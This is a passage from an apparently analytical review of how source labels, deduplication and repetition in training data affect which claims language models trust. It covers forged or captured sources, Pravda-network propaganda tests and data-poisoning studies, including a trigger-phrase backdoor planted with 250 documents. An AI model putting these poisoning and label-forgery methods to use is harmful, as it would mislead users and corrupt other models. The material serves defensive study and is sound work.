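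Part of that rise comes from answers that no longer attribute the claim to the prompt. In a smaller experiment with 40 training claims, the original model accepted 30% of new false claims, including 8% that it accepted without citing the prompt. After training, it accepted 57%, including 32% without citing the prompt. The tag thus made the model more likely to accept false claims and less likely to cite the prompt when it did, which is nearly the opposite of what people hope source labels will do.

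The tagged model's belief was weaker than belief from separate finetuning. The model backed down more often when a user twice insisted that authoritative sources contradicted the claim. Further training that rewarded the model for accepting claims without citing the tag raised the belief rate on several tests. Those gains are harder to interpret because the training rewarded nearly the same behaviour that the tests measure.

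The model's internal activations suggest that training changed more than how it answered. Sutradhar and Roger used a tool that translates these activations into words, and measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared while the model answered. When the tag contained a false claim, the original model showed many of these words, while the trained model showed about as few as it did for a true claim.

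The experiment shows that a model can learn to trust a source label heavily even when the label has no record of accuracy. The training documents always agreed with the tagged claims, so the model learned to trust the tag, even though many of the claims were absurd. To make a label mean "this source is usually right", a developer would have to include training examples where the labelled source is wrong and other text shows the error.

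### Whether models should defer to institutions

The experiments show which sources models trust, but people disagree about which sources models should trust. Schuster and colleagues think trust in institutions is generally good. One reason is that institutions are usually better checked. A newspaper has editors and publishes corrections, and a civil registry keeps records that other people can inspect, while an anonymous account may have none of these checks. Ahdritz and Kleiman likewise reserve their most trusted category for sources with editorial review. If a registry and an anonymous account make conflicting claims and there is no other evidence, it is sensible to prefer the registry.

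Ashkinaze and colleagues surveyed 299 American users of language models. Most agreed that a model should change its answer more for a reliable source than for an unreliable one, and said they would trust and use a model less if it didn't. This supports having models trust reliable sources, but it doesn't establish how reliable official sources are.

Schuster and colleagues conclude that no ranking of sources is right in every context. They argue that institutions can be captured by the interests they are supposed to regulate, and that they tend to reproduce the inequalities of the society around them. People from marginalised groups are sometimes more credible about their own situation than the institutions that describe it. Schuster and colleagues also cite a 1951 experiment in which American readers found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet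 newspaper *Pravda*.

Much of the disagreement goes away once trust depends on the claim as well as the source. Suppose a transport agency is right 95% of the time on routine matters and an independent engineer 80% of the time, so the agency is usually the one to believe when they disagree. But suppose the agency is right only half the time about the safety of its own bridges, because admitting a fault would be expensive, while the engineer is still right 80% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, the agency alone is right in 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% of cases and the engineer alone in 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%. So when only one of them is right about a bridge's safety, it is the engineer four times out of five. A model that always preferred the agency would do well on routine matters such as opening dates but badly on bridge safety, which matters most.

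*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) says a core limitation of global source ratings is that a source's credibility depends on the claim. Models can already adjust for subject to some degree. When Khan and colleagues had models choose reading for a seminar, the models picked papers labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time if the subject was medicine and 19% if it was computer vision. However, a source's interests are harder to know than its speciality, because a journal's name indicates its field but an agency's name doesn't indicate what the agency would rather not admit.

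Another reason for caution is that models may share the same errors. The nine models in Yang and Menczer's study tended to misjudge the same outlets in the same way, so if one of them wrongly distrusted a good source, the others probably would too. People's errors vary more, so some readers will trust a good source that others dismiss.

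## Reposts, quotations and repeated copies

Agreement between sources is strong evidence only if the sources are independent. Eight web pages may give the same wrong year because seven of them copied the first. A label with one web address per document identifies where a crawler found the text, but not where the text originated, how many other sites carry it, or whether the person who posted it believed it.

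### Five ways to print the same year

The table gives invented examples of pages that all contain the claim that the bridge opened in 1923.

| Where the claim appears | What this shows about the year |
|---|---|
| Forty newspapers print the same agency story | One reporter's finding, plus any checking the editors did |
| A blogger writes: "Ignore the leaflet that has the bridge opening in 1923. The steel wasn't ordered until 1930." | Evidence against 1923 |
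| Someone shares a photo of scaffolding with the caption "Opened 1923, under repair since 1924" | Very little, because it's a joke about the repairs |
| A content farm, a site that mass-produces pages to sell advertising, republishes a forum post with a few words changed | Nothing beyond the original post |
| An engineer shares the forum post and adds: "I checked this against the contract. Correct." | Evidence for 1923 from a second and perhaps better source |

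An ordinary language model is trained to predict 1923 on every one of these pages. Putting an address in front could even mislead the model, because the address would link the blog to a year that the blogger rejects, even though the blogger may be an excellent source. The model can take the rejection into account here because it comes before the quotation. If the rejection came afterwards, the model would have predicted the year before reaching it.

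### Eight posters or one

Bayes' rule shows how much copying matters. Suppose the bridge opened in either 1932 or 1923, with both years equally likely before anyone consults a source. An archive that is right 95% of the time gives 1932. It is 0.95/0.05 = 19 times as likely to give that year if it is correct as if 1923 is, so the odds are 19 to 1 for 1932. A forum poster who is right 60% of the time gives 1923, which on its own would make the odds 0.60/0.40 = 1.5 to 1 for that year.

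If eight such posters each found out the year independently, their factors multiply:

1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6

This narrowly outweighs the archive, giving odds of 25.6/19 ≈ 1.35 to 1 for 1923, or a probability of about 57%. But if seven of the posters copied the first without checking, the eight posts together count as only 1.5, the same as one post. The odds are then 19/1.5 ≈ 12.7 to 1 for 1932, or a probability of about 93%.

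| Posters who found out the year independently | Probability of 1932 |
|---|---|
| 1 (the other seven copied) | 93% |
| 4 | 79% |
| 7 | 53% |
| 8 | 43% |

In every row, the corpus contains nine pages, so a source-blind model that copies frequencies would always give 1932 a probability of 11%. A reader who knew exactly how reliable each site is would still need to know who copied whom to choose between the rows.

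Assuming only two possible years often understates the value of independent agreement. Suppose instead that there are ten possible years, all equally likely at first, and that a mistaken source is equally likely to give any of the nine wrong ones. Two independent posters who agree would slightly outweigh the archive, because they would rarely make the same mistake. Eight copies of one post would still leave 1932 about 89% likely.

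Real mistakes aren't spread so evenly, though. Several people could independently mix up 1923 and 1932, which differ only in the order of the last two digits, or they could all have read the same misprinted plaque. Either way, their agreement would be weaker evidence than the multiplication suggests.

A copy can also carry some evidence of its own. Its factor is

P(someone shares the post, if it is right) / P(someone shares the post, if it is wrong)

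A repost multiplies the odds that a post is correct by the reposter's chance of sharing a correct post divided by their chance of sharing an incorrect one. For a content farm that copies everything, this factor is 1, so the copy adds no evidence. An editor who reprints 30% of correct posts but only 10% of incorrect ones adds a factor of 3, twice the original poster's factor. If people share surprising mistakes more often than dull facts, the factor falls below 1, and each further share should make a reader slightly more doubtful. Repost context therefore has to include information about why people share a text, as well as the fact that they shared it.

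### Which copy survives

Deduplication seems to solve the problem, since it turns eight identical posts into one. But the surviving address often isn't the original one.

When texts are identical, the *Olmo 3* pipeline keeps an arbitrary copy, and the *CORTEX* (2026) pipeline keeps the first in file order. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes a corpus of Polish writing from before 1918, keeps the longest of the near-copies. *K2-V2* (2025), the report on an open model with 70 billion parameters, keeps copies from curated collections over ordinary web pages, and newer copies over older ones. That rule should favour a Wikipedia article over a website that mirrors it, but between two ordinary web pages it could easily favour the repost because the repost is newer.

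If a text appears at k addresses and the rule ignores which came first, the original address is kept with a probability of about 1/k. That is one in eight for a forum post with seven copies. It is one in forty at best for an agency story in forty newspapers, and the agency's own page may not be in the corpus.

This could distort what a model learns about each site's reliability. An aggregator that republishes the county archive's pages would sometimes get credit for them, and the archive would lose some of its best pages. Networks that mass-produce copies could exploit this.

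Deduplication can also mistake a rejection for a copy. Programs that look for near-copies often break each text into overlapping five-word sequences and compare the sets. Their measure, Jaccard similarity, is the number of sequences the texts share divided by the number that appear in either. Suppose a blogger reproduces a 300-word article beneath a 20-word comment explaining that it is wrong. The article has 296 five-word sequences and the blog post has 316, including all of the article's, so if no sequence repeats the similarity is

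296/316 ≈ 0.94

*Wieszcz-XIX* treats anything at or above 0.8 as a duplicate. It keeps the longest copy, which here would be the blogger's version. A rule that kept the article instead would delete the only warning that the article was wrong.

This kind of matching would keep all eight of the original forum posts, even if seven people had paraphrased the first. *CuraWeb* (2026) adds a second stage, semantic deduplication, to catch near-duplicates that the first stage misses. The first stage cut 23.29 billion documents to 7.97 billion, and the second cut them to 6.42 billion. Semantic deduplication might merge the eight forum posts. But because honest independent reports of the same fact have much the same meaning, it might also merge eight posts by people who had each looked up the year, which would delete real evidence.

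How copies are grouped depends somewhat on the software. *From Zero to Hero* (2026), which describes an Armenian web corpus, compared two deduplication programs on the same 100,000 documents. They agreed on whether to keep or remove 99.2% of the documents, but the second program exactly reproduced only 71.9% of the first one's groups. These differences in grouping have little effect on the size of a corpus, but they matter more when counting the copies of a claim.

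### Most repeats are not reposts

Most repetition in web corpora seems to have nothing to do with people passing on a claim. *Dolma* (2024), which describes an open corpus of three trillion tokens, reports that removing repeated addresses, mostly from the crawler visiting the same page again, cut the number of documents by 53.2%. Removing identical texts at different addresses, such as one news story in several newspapers, cut the remainder by 14.9%, or about 7% of the original documents. That 7% includes some empty pages but leaves out copies with even slight changes.

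Repeated crawls of the same page can still give a source more weight. FineWeb removes near-copies within each web snapshot but not across snapshots, so a page that appears in ten snapshots can enter the corpus ten times. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) describes a collection of state media articles that inherits this approach. When its developers kept only the latest version at each address, the English part fell from 79 million articles to 21 million. A model trained on the larger set would see each address nearly four times on average, without any outlet having confirmed another's story.

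The size of a group of copies gives some clue to why the copies exist. According to *K2-V2*, small groups are typically successive versions of one page, such as a staff list that changes over the years. Groups of 1,000 or more are usually standard text such as disclaimers and terms and conditions. Developers also repeat some sources deliberately, as they did in The Pile, an older corpus in which *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) found 139 million documents with at least one exact copy.

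A count of copies therefore combines copies from repeated crawling, legal boilerplate, deliberate repetition and reposting. *LLM360 K2* (2025), which describes an earlier 65-billion-parameter model, notes that people may repost a well-regarded article across several sites, which would make the count a sign of endorsement. But the count alone can't distinguish that article from a page that a crawler visited often.

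### Putting the repetition back

Several developers nevertheless use the number of copies as a sign of quality. They keep one copy of each text, record how many there were, and repeat some texts during training. *K2-V2* uses three repetitions for texts with 2 to 5 copies, rising to ten for those with more than 1,000. *FineWeb2* (2025) argues that the most heavily copied texts shouldn't receive the most weight because they are generally of lower quality. Its quality filters removed an unusually large share of the French texts that appeared only once and of those that appeared most often. *FineWeb2* therefore gives the most repetitions to texts whose number of copies has the lowest removal rate. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), on European Portuguese, caps the weight of texts with very many copies because such heavy copying suggests spam or boilerplate.

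Repeating texts this way generally improved test scores in *FineWeb2*, so the number of copies seems to be a useful sign of quality. But it is a poor way to settle a disputed fact. Suppose the eight forum posts are word-for-word copies, and a source-blind model reproduces the frequencies in its training text.

| Treatment | Forum text | Archive text | Probability of 1932 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every page | 8 times | Once | 11% |
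| Keep one copy of each text | Once | Once | 50% |
| Repeat by number of copies, as in *K2-V2* | 5 times | Once | 17% |
| Bayes' rule, knowing that seven posts are copies | | | 93% |

Deduplication helps a lot here, but the repetition undoes most of the benefit. Even with one copy of each, a frequency count gives only 50% because it weights the archive and the forum equally. Reaching 93% requires both a correct count of independent sources and an estimate of each one's reliability.

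In *xGen-small Technical Report*, Nijkamp, Pang and colleagues (2025) describe a more informative record. They store how many web snapshots a text appeared in, as a sign of longevity, and how many domains carried it, as a sign of breadth. They also keep several near-copies from each group instead of one. They argue that developers should record natural frequency and use it openly when choosing training text, rather than let it affect the choice unnoticed through incomplete deduplication. The number of domains measures reach better than a raw count of copies does, but one news agency story carried by forty newspapers would still count as forty domains.

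Developers can also keep the addresses themselves. *RefinedGAW* (Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues, 2026) is a corpus built from 26 crawls of German academic websites between 2012 and 2025. Exact deduplication cut its web documents by 86%, from 786 million to 111 million. For each remaining text, the developers recorded the addresses, the crawls that found it, the times of capture and links to other versions from the same address. With that record, a developer could at least label a text with the earliest address where a crawler found it.

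The earliest capture is only a guess at the origin, especially when crawls are about six months apart. The record also treats a text with one changed word as new, so it wouldn't connect a paraphrase or quotation with its source. Still, the record shows that repeated text can be removed without losing its history.

### When the copies are in the prompt

Repetition within a prompt can also outweigh a better source. Schuster and colleagues gave models conflicting claims from a government agency and a social media user, and the models usually favoured the agency. They then added support for the social media claim in three ways and measured how far each moved the models' average preference, in percentage points of probability, from its level without the added support.

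| Support for the social media claim | Independent sources | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables, each from a different user | 2 | 33.90 |
| One table naming both users | 2 | 6.17 |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 1 | 30.04 |

The first two arrangements contain the same evidence, since two users agree in both. Yet all 13 models switched to the social media claim when they saw two tables, and generally stayed with the agency's claim when one table named both users. The third arrangement adds no evidence, but it also made every model switch. The models evidently responded much more to the added text than to a second user's agreement.

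Repeating a table with no source also usually overturned a preference for a named source. Repetition had an even stronger effect when neither claim had a source, so naming sources weakens it somewhat. Schuster and colleagues compare this to the illusory truth effect in psychology, in which people judge a statement to be more accurate after seeing it again.

They then told the models to assess the sources' credibility and added that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice". These instructions moved answers back towards the agency, but usually not far enough to restore the original ranking. The largest Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, was an exception. Telling the models only to assess credibility worked slightly less well.

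Finetuning worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained a copy of Gemma 3 4B to answer a prompt with a repeated table as the original model had answered the same prompt without the repetition. Writing D for a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, the training loss was

loss = 0.2 × D(original model, no repeat ‖ new model, no repeat) + 0.8 × D(original model, no repeat ‖ new model, repeat)

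The first term preserves the model's ordinary preferences, and the second penalises the model for changing its answer when a table appears twice. The training prompts attributed claims to newspapers and private individuals, while the test used government agencies and social media users as sources, along with new fictional subjects.

| Conflict | Measure | Original model | Finetuned, with credibility instruction |
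|---|---|---|---|
| Agency against no source | Preference for the agency without repetition | 29.6 | 21.5 |
| Agency against no source | Shift caused by repetition | 45.9 | 9.55 |
| Agency against social media | Preference for the agency without repetition | 3.4 | 9.1 |
| Agency against social media | Shift caused by repetition | 33.2 | 7.2 |

The reduction from 45.9 to 9.55 is 79.2%, the largest the researchers report. The agency now keeps its lead when the other claim appears twice. Against a social media user, though, the lead is only about 2 points (9.1 minus 7.2). These figures are averages over seven training runs and reflect both the finetuning and an instruction to consider credibility, so the improvement is not due to finetuning alone.

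It is also uncertain how well this would work outside the experiment. The researchers finetuned only one small model, and the repeated tables were identical, whereas search results often contain paraphrases. The models answered without reasoning first, and a model that reasons at length might detect that two tables are the same. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that deleting duplicates would solve the problem in their setup. They argue that duplicates would be harder to find in a real search system, and that deleting them without regard to their sources would be inappropriate. For instance, if an archive and a forum publish the same sentence, the system should keep the archive's copy.

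### Pretraining on threads and quotations

No published pretraining experiment seems to have kept information about reposts or quotations and tested whether it changes which claims a model treats as true. If there is an exception, it is most likely in work on social media posts, because platforms record shares directly. Several projects have kept related information for other purposes.

The closest comparison is in *Dolma*, which tested three ways of arranging Reddit discussions. It trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on separate posts, on partial threads that joined comments into a dialogue, and on full threads that put the opening post and all its replies in one document. Separate posts gave the best scores, perhaps because the formatting of the joined threads was artificial. But the scores came from general benchmarks such as HellaSwag, which don't measure whether reading a claim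 together with its correction makes a model less likely to repeat the claim.

The final corpus would probably be poor training for that. It stores each post as a separate document and leaves out comments with fewer than 500 characters or fewer than 3 votes. A long post that gives the wrong year for the bridge could therefore stay in, while a reply such as "No, 1932, it's in the county archive" would be too short to keep.

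Other developers keep discussions together. *K2-V2* rebuilt threads from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, so that each question appears with its answers and comments. The report doesn't compare this with using separate posts. Researchers have also trained smaller models on the structure of discussions, though for purposes that don't involve deciding which user is right. *Conversation Modeling to Predict Derailment* (2023) trained a model to match each new comment to the earlier one it replied to, in order to help predict when a conversation would go wrong. *Can Unsupervised Knowledge Transfer from Social Discussions Help Argument Mining?* (2022) put a marker before each post identifying the user who wrote it, to help a model find arguments.

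Norlund and Stenbom (2021), in *Building a Swedish Open-Domain Conversational Language Model*, trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on Flashback, a large Swedish forum where users often quote the post they are answering. They kept those quotations in the training text because quotations give a reply its context. In a small study, most of the three human judges found no sign of a machine author in 68% of the model's replies, compared with 95% of the human ones. They thought 48% of the model's replies added information, compared with 83% of the human ones. The judges weren't asked whether the replies were true. The model often failed to quote earlier posts correctly, so the researchers stopped it from quoting during the test. Models have improved a great deal since then, but this failure shows that keeping quotations in the training text doesn't guarantee that a model learns who said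 what.

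## How trusted source signals can be forged, bought or captured

If a model learns to trust a county archive more than a forum, anyone who wants it to repeat a false date has a reason to get text attributed to the archive. An attacker could forge the source label, change the text under a genuine label, or take over a name that already has a good reputation.

| Method | Example | Does the label give the true address? |
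|---|---|---|
| Forged label | A forum post opens with a line giving the archive's address | No |
| Imitation address | A new site's address differs from the archive's by one letter | Yes |
| Paid placement | The archive's site carries an advertiser's article about the bridge | Yes |
| Edited page | A visitor changes the date on a page that anyone can edit | Yes |
| Lapsed domain | The archive stops paying for its address and a stranger buys it | Yes |
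| Capture | A new director orders staff to change the records | Yes |

Only the forged label gives a wrong address. A developer who labels every page correctly is still exposed to the other five methods.

### Borrowed names and new owners

Imitation works because readers and models often recognise a source by its name or style. Euronews (2025) describes a fabricated report, in the style of the Romanian news outlet Digi24, which claimed that a Moldovan politician had compared Moldovans to sheep. Six chatbots repeated the story as fact, and several linked to the Pravda network, a large group of sites that republish pro-Kremlin material.

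In another test, described in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), Meta AI credited the French magazine *Le Point* with a report it never published. The story came from a video that imitated the magazine. Address labels should help against such fakes, because a forger can copy an outlet's style much more easily than its address.

An address can also change hands, because anyone can buy a domain name once its owner stops renewing it. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied ten image datasets that consist of lists of addresses, so each user downloads whatever the addresses hold that day. For less than $60 a year, a buyer could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset. The researchers bought some of the lapsed domains, served no images from them, and confirmed from the incoming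 requests that people were still downloading the datasets. They looked for signs of earlier attacks of this kind and found none.

Text corpora built from Common Crawl are less exposed to a change in domain ownership, because the crawl stores the page itself and a new owner can't alter an old snapshot. But the next snapshot will contain the new owner's text under the same domain name. A corpus that combines many years of snapshots would then put two unrelated publishers under one label.

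Wikipedia editors usually undo vandalism quickly, but training corpora use periodic snapshots, which preserve whatever a page contained at that moment. Without making any edits themselves, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have got false edits into 6.5% of English articles. The estimate was higher for most of the other languages they studied. These estimates do not account for Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing or its power to ban users.

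Slower methods are already in use. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, from a research group at the Atlantic Council, describes Wikipedia articles that link to Pravda sites. According to InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site, Bloomberg obtained internal documents from a sanctioned Russian firm that planned Wikipedia-style reference sites. The firm set up at least three before the hosting company blocked them. A German project called for about 200,000 pages. These projects were meant to influence search engines and chatbots.

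Paid text gets into training data too. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) tested whether Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, would continue known texts when given their openings. The model reproduced, almost word for word, a press release promoting a documentary by China's state broadcaster. DFRLab also examined Glassbridge, a network of sites run by Chinese public relations firms. The crawler had saved the network's ordinary articles as empty pages, because they load only in a browser, but it could read the paid press releases on the same sites.

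A label that gives only the domain gives advertisers' articles the same reputation as the site's own. A full URL might show that an article is in a sponsored section, which is one reason to use longer labels regardless of their effect on test scores.

Capture is the hardest case to detect, since the name, address and often the staff stay the same. In 2025, State Media Monitor, a database of state and public media, reclassified the U.S. Agency for Global Media, the parent of Voice of America, from independent to controlled. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* applies the 2025 classification to pages from every year since 2013. This counts 58.3% of its 15.7 million English pages from American state media as controlled, compared with none under the 2024 classification. Whether or not the new classification is right, a single undated label can't describe an outlet both before and after such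 a change.

Broad labels have a similar problem even when no outlet changes hands. In the same dataset, controlled outlets' share of English state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Much of the recent rise happened because independent broadcasters blocked web crawlers. A model that learned from the older pages how far to trust the label "state broadcaster" would apply that level of trust to a very different group of outlets.

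A patient attacker could also build a reputation from nothing by setting up a network of sites that confirm one another's routine facts. The sites could earn a good record this way before publishing the claims they were set up to spread.

### The cost of misplaced trust

Suppose, as before, that 95% of the pages under the archive's label are correct, so the label deserves odds of 19 to 1. An attacker then replaces a tenth of the pages, chosen at random, with falsehoods. Accuracy falls to

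0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.855

and the odds the label deserves fall to 0.855/0.145 ≈ 5.9. A model trained on the earlier record still applies 19.

With no other evidence, the model is right to choose the archive's answer but is much too confident in it. Its predicted error rate is 5%, and its actual error rate is 14.5%. This overconfidence does more harm when other sources disagree. If six of the earlier forum posters, each worth odds of 1.5, independently contradict the archive, their combined odds against it are 1.5⁶ ≈ 11.4. The model's odds for the archive are then 19/11.4, a probability of about 63%. The correct odds are 5.9/11.4, or about 34%, so the model repeats the archive's answer when it should switch. The same happens with five or seven posters.

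Attackers can concentrate false pages on one subject, and they have no reason to choose pages at random. Suppose the archive has 1,000 pages, 120 of them about bridge safety, and the attacker puts all 100 false pages among those 120. Of the other 20 safety pages, 19 are correct, so accuracy on the subject is 19/120, or about 16%. The label is now evidence against a page's claims about bridge safety, yet the archive's overall accuracy is still 85.5%. If the attacker planted only ten false pages, all about one bridge, overall accuracy would be 94%, and hardly anyone would notice the change.

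A trained model may do worse than this arithmetic suggests. In experiments by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, a tag with a 95% record could outweigh contrary evidence.

### Planted text in training data

An attacker can change a model by controlling a very small share of its training corpus. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the phrase, even though the largest had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

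These results are weak evidence of how many pages it would take to plant a false fact, because the trigger phrase was new to the model and nothing in the clean text contradicted the planted documents. A false date for a bridge would have to compete with every page that gives the right date. The more of those pages there are, the more false ones an attacker would presumably need, so an obscure fact with a single correct page would be the easiest target.

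*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* reports that replacing 0.001% of the training tokens in The Pile with medical misinformation made the resulting models more likely to make harmful medical errors. For vaccines, 2,000 false articles that cost $5 to generate led to a 4.8% increase in harmful content, according to figures quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. The study's supplement shows that most of the medical terms in The Pile come from PubMed's papers and abstracts. Source labels would therefore have separated much of the sound medical text from articles planted on ordinary websites, but the models had no labels, so it is unknown whether labels would have protected them.

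Showing that planted text has changed a model is harder outside the laboratory. DFRLab counted 37 English articles from the Pravda network in Common Crawl in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. That is still a tiny share of a monthly crawl, which holds roughly 2 billion pages, but it could be most of the crawl's pages on a narrow subject.

The training data for the Llama model that the group tested ended in December 2023, so most of those articles are too recent to be in it. The model did reproduce an article that the crawler had saved at least 17 times, a piece by the Russian state outlet RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. But the researchers could not get it to reproduce anything from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 pages in the crawl. A page in Common Crawl may never enter a given model's training data, and a model that can continue an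 article from its opening sentence doesn't necessarily treat the article as true.

The best evidence of an effect through training concerns state media in China. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of an open training corpus for long passages shared with articles that the government had scripted or promoted. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia.

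Researchers gave Llama 2 13B additional pretraining on different kinds of Chinese text. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model answered questions about China's government more favourably than the original model nearly 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news and ordinary Chinese web pages had a similar but weaker effect. A favourable answer isn't necessarily false, so the experiment shows a change in slant more clearly than a change in accuracy.

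The study's most important finding for source labels is that only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news domain. The rest were on other sites, where a label would correctly name the site but not show that the text began as a government script. A model could learn to discount every official outlet and still absorb most of this material from sites whose labels gave no reason for doubt.

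Waight and colleagues ran their tests in 2023 and 2024. Messing, one of the researchers, later repeated the memorisation test on newer models, which completed phrases typical of state media at substantially higher rates. This may be partly because newer models memorise more text of every kind.

### Live search and the argument over Pravda

Most public tests of whether chatbots repeat propaganda can't show that it affected their training, because the chatbots search the web before answering. The best-known dispute began in March 2025, when the ratings company NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on false claims spread by the Pravda network. According to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, the chatbots repeated the claims in 33.5% of answers, debunked them in 48.2% and were inconclusive in the rest. NewsGuard suggested that the network was deliberately "grooming"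 language models by flooding the web with text for them to train on or retrieve.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* reached a very different figure a month later. Its researchers asked four chatbots 13 questions, four times each from each of two cities, for 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually while casting doubt on the story. Nearly all the citations came from narrow questions about details that mainstream outlets had not covered. The researchers blame data voids, subjects on which a search finds little reliable material. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts and for counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that repeated it.

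Their own 416 answers came from only 13 questions, with 32 answers to each, so replacing one question could have moved the 5% figure by several points. Later tests have produced figures both above and below NewsGuard's.

| Test | Claims tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | Spread by the Pravda network | 33.5% repeated the claim |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, April 2025 | Spread by the Pravda network | 5% supported the claim |
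| NewsGuard, August 2025 | False claims in the news | 35% repeated the claim |
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | False claims in the news | More than 28% repeated the claim |
| NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 | Spread by Russia, China and Iran | About 25% failed to debunk the claim |
| GDI, October 2026 | Promoted by pro-Kremlin sites, with little or no mainstream coverage | 70% and 71% repeated the claim |

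The last row comes from GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), which tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large. It counts a claim as repeated even if the answer attributed it to Russia's defence ministry and expressed doubt. Of the answers that repeated a claim, 28% of Claude's and 48% of Mistral's presented it as true. Those are about 20% and 34% of all their answers, much closer to the results of the other tests.

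The pattern fits the data void explanation well, because chatbots do worst when nobody reliable has written about the question. But this doesn't rule out deliberate grooming, which sometimes works because of data voids. A propagandist can create a void by inventing an event. GDI's example is the supposed Russian capture of the Ukrainian town of Volnoye. Reputable outlets had no reason to report on an event that hadn't happened, so a search mostly found the sites that had made the claim.

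Dates help separate the effects of search from those of training. The false stories in NPR's test first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, and the researchers tested the chatbots in mid-July, so the chatbots are very unlikely to have learned most of these stories in pretraining. Common Crawl held only 37 English Pravda articles in late 2024, so training on Pravda pages is unlikely to explain much of NewsGuard's result from March 2025. The models could still have learned the same claims from other sites, since the Pravda network mostly republishes material from elsewhere.

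NewsGuard also links the trend to search. In its regular audits, the share of answers repeating false claims rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% a year later. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) attributes the rise to chatbots gaining web access and declining fewer questions. By January 2026 the figure had fallen to a little over 28%, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), though the claims tested change from one audit to the next.

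GDI tried to remove the effect of search by blocking 191 sites. Of 34 matched answers, 30 drew on those sites without the block and one did with it. Yet the number of answers that agreed with the false claim was about the same, at 10 and 13. The difference is less than one standard error, and with so few answers the test could have missed a moderate benefit. If blocking does have little effect, the claims must be reaching the model from other sites or from its training.

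Most of these tests used English, which may make the problem look smaller than it is. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) compared the news outlets that AI systems cited when asked in English and in a country's own language. State-controlled outlets received 6.0% of citations in English and 16.7% in the local language. Some languages also have less text competing with state media, which supply 17.8% of Uyghur pages in one large open corpus.

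### Whether labels make attacks more or less likely to work

Source labels should help against mass-produced junk. If a model simply reflects how often claims appear in its training data, an attacker can sway it by publishing enough pages. A model that weighs sources by their track record could treat a thousand pages from unknown sites as almost no evidence.

That protection depends on effect 2, which nobody has demonstrated with real web addresses. If models trust unfamiliar websites as readily as the model in the tag experiments trusted a brand new tag, a network could escape a bad reputation by moving to new domains. The Pravda network continually moves to new domains, according to Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives*. Slocum and colleagues' experiment with marked documents also showed that a label doesn't reliably confine a falsehood.

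Labels also change what a trusted page is worth to an attacker. In a corpus without labels, one altered archive page counts as one page. If a model gives the archive odds of 19 and a forum poster 1.5, the same page counts as much as

log 19 / log 1.5 ≈ 7.3

independent posters. For a well-funded attacker, bribing one archivist may then be cheaper than recruiting seven convincing strangers.

It is hard to say how much labelling pretraining text by source adds to the danger, because trusted names already attract attackers. Search engines and readers gave people reasons to imitate newspapers and buy lapsed domains long before anyone proposed such labels. InternetUA reported in July 2026 that Demos, a British think tank, had examined 3,000 answers from five models and warned about false material on sites made to look credible. About one in six answers supported or amplified claims from a sanctioned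 Russian organisation that presents itself as a foundation fighting injustice.

Labels therefore seem likely to reduce the harm from cheap, high-volume attacks but increase the harm from a successful attack on a trusted venue. Attackers could also target the unlabelled cooldown. If a developer reserves it for the most reliable pages, those pages become unusually influential, and a false page that gets in has no label to limit its effect. But Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened one of their attacks, so a clean cooldown might undo some earlier damage. That result makes DFRLab's view that only complete retraining can repair a poisoned model seem too pessimistic, though nobody has shown that a short cooldown would be enough.

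### What could protect a label

The simplest safeguard is for the crawler to assign the label from the address it visited, never from text on the page. The training software also has to stop a page from imitating the label's format. If labels are ordinary text such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org", a forum post can contain the same line. Fan and colleagues enclosed their addresses between two new tokens, and the software can prevent ordinary text from producing them. Together, these measures should stop forged labels, but they don't address lapsed domains or paid articles.

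Signed provenance ties a text to a publisher more firmly than an address does. C2PA, an open standard developed mainly for images, audio and video, attaches a record of a file's origin and edits, which the publisher signs with a private cryptographic key. Anyone can then check who signed the record and whether the file has changed since. A stranger who bought the archive's lapsed domain would not have the archive's key. But a captured archive still has its key and can sign false dates. Most honest pages also have no signature, so a developer who rejected unsigned text would lose nearly the whole web.

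Developers can protect datasets that are lists of web addresses by storing a cryptographic hash of each file, a fingerprint that changes if the file does. The maintainers of six datasets published such hashes after Carlini and colleagues warned them. The check also rejects many harmless files. In one dataset, 2.9 million images were still online after five years, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, because many sites had resized or re-encoded their pictures.

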